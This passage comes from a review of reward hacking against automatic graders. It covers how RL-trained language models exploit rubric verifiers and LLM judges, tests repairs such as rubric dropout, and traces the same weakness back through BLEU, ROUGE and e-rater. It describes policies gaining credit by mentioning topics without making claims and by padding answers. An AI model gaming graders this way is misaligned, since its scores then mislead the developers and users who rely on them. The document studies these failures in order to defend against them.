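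Dropout makes the reward for relying on a single criterion less dependable, without changing the relative value of the criteria on average. Suppose an answer is 6 points ahead of its group and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it is 6 on half the steps and 0 on the other half, for an average of 3. If six criteria contribute a point each, the average is still 3, but the lead disappears on only about one step in 64. The researchers offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

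They measured reward hacking by the gap between GPT-4o-mini's and Claude's scores for the same answers. These are averages for Qwen3-8B over steps 400 to 600, when the policy trained without dropout was already past its peak:

| Criteria hidden | Claude's score, medical | Gap, medical | Claude's score, science | Gap, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
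| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

In medicine, the best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. The gap between the graders was still large with half the criteria hidden. GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 37.2% of all medical criteria, compared with 40.4% without dropout. Hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none.

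The medical gains may be partly luck. The largest was for Qwen3-4B, whose score rose from 23.2 without dropout to 26.2 with half the criteria hidden. The half-hidden setting was one of the few that the researchers ran twice, and the second run scored 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is larger than the 3.1-point gap between those two runs, but it comes from a single run.

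Random removal, or ordinary dropout, works less well when a rubric contains redundant criteria. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It improved Claude's score over ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point gain comes from a comparison with the weak second run.

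Dropout can also remove the most important criterion. If it removes the claim about density from the balloon rubric, the false answer A meets all the remaining criteria and scores 1, while the correct answer B scores 0.33. The researchers suggest exempting essential criteria from dropout but haven't tested this.

### Conflicts and missing comparisons

Results are mixed on whether changing the weights helps. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Claude's medical score was 27.0 with POW3R and 28.2 with ordinary training. Reweighting didn't help the weighted sum in the ProRubric experiments either. However, MetaRubric gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy misses most often, and Fan and Yoon found that this contributed to its gains, especially on questions about dental X-rays. The findings may be compatible,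 because MetaRubric limits each adjustment to about 20% and combines it with stricter verdicts.

The methods also change the number of criteria in opposite directions. Online elicitation adds about eight criteria to each question, while ProRubric condenses 20 or 30 into at most five groups. The ProRubric experiments suggest that a weighted sum encourages a policy to add material. If so, a longer list of criteria could make answers longer even when every new criterion is sensible.

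Nobody has run all of these repairs on the same policy with the same verifier and test. RubricArmor's comparison with *Chasing the Tail* is the only direct comparison between two of them. Fan and Yoon say they could not compare MetaRubric with many related methods because the code was unreleased. Several repairs could in principle be combined. For example, a developer could attack a rubric before training and hide parts of it afterwards. Combining dropout with joint groups looks riskier, because a wrong answer that fails one criterion in a group would pass the group whenever that criterion was hidden.

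Plain imitation may also be a stronger alternative than most of these papers suggest. In the ProRubric experiments, a model trained to imitate high-scoring answers from the same rubric collection, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on the physicians' consensus criteria, well above both ProRubric and the untrained model. It scored about the same as ProRubric on the specific criteria. However, its 8B version fell 12 points on GPQA, where ProRubric gained 7.

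### Who graded the repaired models?

For six of the repairs, the training grader and the final grader were different models, although in half of them both came from OpenAI.

| Repair | Grader in training | Main grader of open-ended answers | Contribution from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRubric | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | HealthBench criteria, PubMedQA answers |
| ProRubric | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | HealthBench criteria |
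| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | HealthBench and finance criteria |
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | HealthBench criteria |
| Online elicitation | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Starting rubrics and test rubrics |
| Rubric Dropout | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HealthBench criteria |

Physicians helped decide what a good medical answer should contain, but language models judged whether the trained policies' answers contained it. The ProRubric researchers did compare their final grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with physicians' existing verdicts on HealthBench. Its agreement with those verdicts was .62, slightly below the .65 for an average physician. On the criteria about how complex a response should be, its agreement was .45, compared with .57 for an average physician. Reliable grading probably matters most on those criteria when a policy writes 9,800-character answers.

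A second grader also changed the result for ProRubric. Without seeing a rubric, two models compared ProRubric's medical answers with the untrained model's. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 33% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%.

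## Why did the same weakness return in one field after another?

ETS knew by 2001 that repeated paragraphs could fool e-rater, and by 2017 researchers had seen that training on ROUGE made summaries worse. In 2026, rubric verifiers were still giving credit for mentioning a topic instead of making the claim. Perhaps the people who built each new grader had not read about the earlier ones. They may also have relied on tests that could not reveal the weakness, accepted a known risk because human marking was expensive, or kept an old measure because everyone else used it. More than one of these can be true, since habit can explain why a field kept a weak grader but not why it first chose one.

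### Do the fields read each other?

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers who build metrics to compare systems and researchers who build reward models to train them work on nearly the same problem but learn little from each other.

To measure how separate the fields were, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, added papers on LLM judges, and checked what they cited. Gehrmann sorted the cited papers by words in their titles or abstracts: "metric" or "metrics" for metrics research, "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models, and "judge" for LLM judges. Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to another. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models, compared with 15 to 20% within metrics research.

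These figures are rough. The count misses a paper about a metric if its title and abstract never use that word, and "policy" can bring in papers that have nothing to do with grading text. Gehrmann advises caution about the exact numbers, although samples of 100 or 200 papers gave similar results. The search found only 76 papers on LLM judges. Without a comparison with other neighbouring fields, it is also hard to tell how low 10% is.

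Reward-model researchers also cite mostly recent work, with 62.2% of their citations going to papers less than two years old, compared with 46.8% for metrics researchers. Someone reading back only two years from 2025 would miss Paulus and colleagues' broken summaries by six years. But a fast-growing field has more new papers to cite, so some of this difference would exist even if everyone read widely.

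Gehrmann also tested whether the separation had practical drawbacks. In one test, reward models must pick which of two translations people rated higher. The test's creators had concluded that the harder pairs needed more sophisticated methods, without trying any existing translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022. The table gives the percentage of harder pairs each grader judged correctly.

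| Grader | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi beat both much larger models on translations into Chinese, came within a point of the better one on translations into German, and did worse than both on translations into English. In another test, graders had to decide whether an article supported its summary. A metric trained on human ratings of similar summaries correlated at .59 with the raters, while prompted language models, including GPT-5, reached .50 at most.

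So reward-model researchers had overlooked some useful tools. But neither test involved text with the right words and the wrong meaning, so the tests don't show that wider reading would have prevented unearned credit. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE's weaknesses themselves, and their early reward model could still be exploited. The citation analysis also leaves out essay scoring and web search, where much of this history took place. The gap may be closing, since *LLM Judges as Raters* cites Attali and Burstein's description of e-rater alongside recent work on LLM judges.

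### What the validation studies measured

Researchers normally check an automatic measure against human judgments before they trust it. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Its standard for judging them comes from medicine, where a trial may measure the amount of virus in patients' blood instead of waiting to see how long they live. A German institute that assesses treatments accepts such a substitute only if it correlates well with the outcome that matters. Following this approach, Reiter classed correlations of .85 or more as high, .70 to .85 as medium, and lower positive ones as low.

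BLEU's correlation with human judgments was mostly medium or high when it compared whole translation systems, but poor for individual translations and for programs that write other kinds of text. Even for whole systems, the results were unstable. At one annual evaluation of news translation from English to German, BLEU's correlation with human rankings was −.43 in 2009, .83 in 2013 and .22 in 2014. The 2014 figure uses a different correlation formula, which may explain part of the drop. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the systems' texts, and all of those correlations were low or negative. No paper measured the effect on real users.

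Reinforcement learning rewards individual texts, and the evidence did not support using BLEU to score those. Reiter recorded the type of system, the language and the kind of human evaluation behind each correlation, but not whether developers had tuned the systems to raise their BLEU scores. Even this careful review therefore can't show how well the correlations hold when systems are optimized for BLEU.

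Researchers have often checked LLM judges less thoroughly than this. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. The share of papers that used an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 254 of the 679 papers with a judge compared its verdicts with people's. In a smaller sample that the researchers read themselves, judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the typical correlation for fluency and coherence was around .4 or lower.

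LLM judges in medicine also often go untested for bias. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies, of which 13 involved no human experts and 36 tested for no biases. One study tested whether its judge preferred longer answers, and none tested for a preference for certain formatting. In 27 studies, every judge was a GPT model. Such a judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as another GPT model whose text it grades, and so approve errors that neither can recognize.

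A single agreement figure also hides which people the judge agrees with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlations were .43 to .61 with three experts but only .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings were not random, because each worker's ratings correlated at about .62 with the average of the others. The experts had seen one another's first scores before settling on their final scores, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), combining the ratings of people who disagree into one label can also make a judge look as good as or better than a human rater.

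Average agreement is especially misleading when a program uses the scores to choose between answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), an LLM judge scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at .47 with the reference labels overall, but choosing the answer it scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have given. Within a single prompt, the correlation was .27, and the judge gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs of answers.

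Suppose a judge gives every answer to an easy question a 9 and every answer to a hard question a 3. Its scores may agree quite well with people's overall, since answers to easy questions tend to be better, but they don't show which answer to a given question is better. GRPO, the algorithm behind many of the rubric experiments, learns from differences between the scores of answers to the same question, so it would learn nothing from this judge.

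High agreement is still useful evidence. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the verifier that agreed better with experts was also harder to exploit. Alaofi and colleagues saw a similar tendency with stuffed passages, though not for every prompt. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement with a chosen reference is only one part of validity, and that researchers should also consider what happens when people act on the scores.

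### Known risks and the price of human marking

The people who built these graders often understood the tools' limits. BLEU's designers wanted to help developers quickly "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", and Reiter concluded that the evidence supports this use for translation. The e-rater and AutoNuggetizer researchers also warned against relying too heavily on those systems.

People used the programs anyway because human evaluation was so slow. Lin estimated that a single human evaluation of summaries took thousands of hours. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) says that an automatic metric is "virtually free to run" once a reference translation exists. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) says that BLEU and ROUGE stayed popular despite the criticism because there was "no other feasible alternative".

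For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 and surveyed 61 people who build and study text-generation systems about how they evaluate them. Half of the survey respondents ranked access to expert annotators among the three resources that most limited their evaluations, and 37% put the cost of crowdworkers in their top three. One interviewee wanted more than a good BLEU or ROUGE score before approving a language model. Yet half of the respondents considered automatic metrics a reliable way to assess systems, so not everyone who used a metric saw it as a risk. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts.

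Many respondents tried to save money by combining automatic metrics with human raters. Of those who used crowdworkers, 47% said they always or often did so only for models that had already scored well on automatic metrics. This is sensible if the metric is sound, but if it gives too little credit to good paraphrases, the models that write them never reach the human raters, so nobody discovers the mistake.

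But cheap LLM judges have not simply replaced human evaluators. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include a human evaluation.

### Why BLEU outlasted its rivals

Translation researchers kept using BLEU although they had many other automatic metrics to choose from. Marie and colleagues read 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020 and found that 98.8% used BLEU. In 74.3% of the papers, BLEU was the only evidence of translation quality, and in 2019 and 2020 this rose to 82.1%. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said were better. Of these, 89% were never used in a translation paper at the main conferences other than the one that introduced them. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*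 (2024) found BLEU in 341 of the 345 papers it counted and COMET in about a tenth of them.

Cost can't explain this. One of the rivals, chrF, compares short runs of letters, takes as little computing power to run as BLEU and comes in the same free software. It also agrees better with human judgments. In a 2020 contest for Japanese-to-English translation, one system scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than another, a gap most papers would have treated as clear evidence that it was better. But the other system scored higher on both chrF and the human evaluation. The researchers must also have known about the alternatives, since colleagues presented many of them at the same conferences.

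Researchers most likely kept using BLEU because everyone else reported it. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of translation papers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, and a researcher who switched to chrF would have had fewer scores to copy. Reviewers added to the pressure, and one was "rather suspicious" of a paper that left BLEU out. But many of these comparisons were unreliable, because BLEU depends on details such as how a program splits text into words and treats punctuation. Marie and colleagues raised one system's score from 36.6 to 39.5 by changing only such details, without improving the translations.

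Other surveys also point to habit. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 55% of respondents ranked existing standards and practices among the three considerations that guided them most. The share was 67% among academics and 43% among everyone else, which makes sense if publishing is part of the pressure. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) examined 634 uses of metrics in papers from 2023. Researchers gave no reason for 76.9% of them, and for another 10.3% they said only that they were following previous work.

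Specialists in text generation resisted for a time. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, recalls that around 2010 they insisted on human evaluation, while translation papers were expected to use BLEU and summarization papers ROUGE. Yet by 2023, according to Schmidtová and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE made up a larger share of the metrics at the specialists' conference than in text-generation papers at a leading general conference.

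There is less evidence about vendors. Reiter notes that AI companies pay for much of the research on evaluation and want their own systems to do well, but this gives them a reason to choose favorable tests rather than to keep old ones. Shared leaderboards create a similar risk. Gehrmann warns reward-model researchers against keeping outdated default models and benchmarks, and recommends that metrics researchers replace their own defaults more readily.

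### Telling the explanations apart

Habit best explains why BLEU stayed in use for so long, but it doesn't explain the weakness well. Google constantly changed its ranking, yet publishers kept finding ways to make worthless pages match queries. Rubric verifiers had the same weakness, and in 2025 they were too new for anyone to be using them out of habit.

People built automatic graders because human marking is expensive, but that doesn't explain why they so rarely tested the graders on text written to fool them. BABEL and the nonsense answers from Ding and colleagues show that such tests were affordable, but a grader could be accepted without them if it agreed with people on ordinary texts. Training a policy against a grader to see what the policy learns is much more expensive, so cost may be a fair excuse for omitting that test.

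It is harder to say how much reading more widely would have helped. ETS learned from its own experiment, but BABEL still fooled e-rater in 2014. Knowing about one trick helped ETS block it but did little against the next. A fair test would compare teams that differed only in what they had read, but no such comparison exists.

Some of the repetition may have an ordinary explanation. In every field, developers began with texts from people or programs that were not yet exploiting the grader, so a grader that relied on words rather than meaning looked accurate, even to careful researchers who knew the history.
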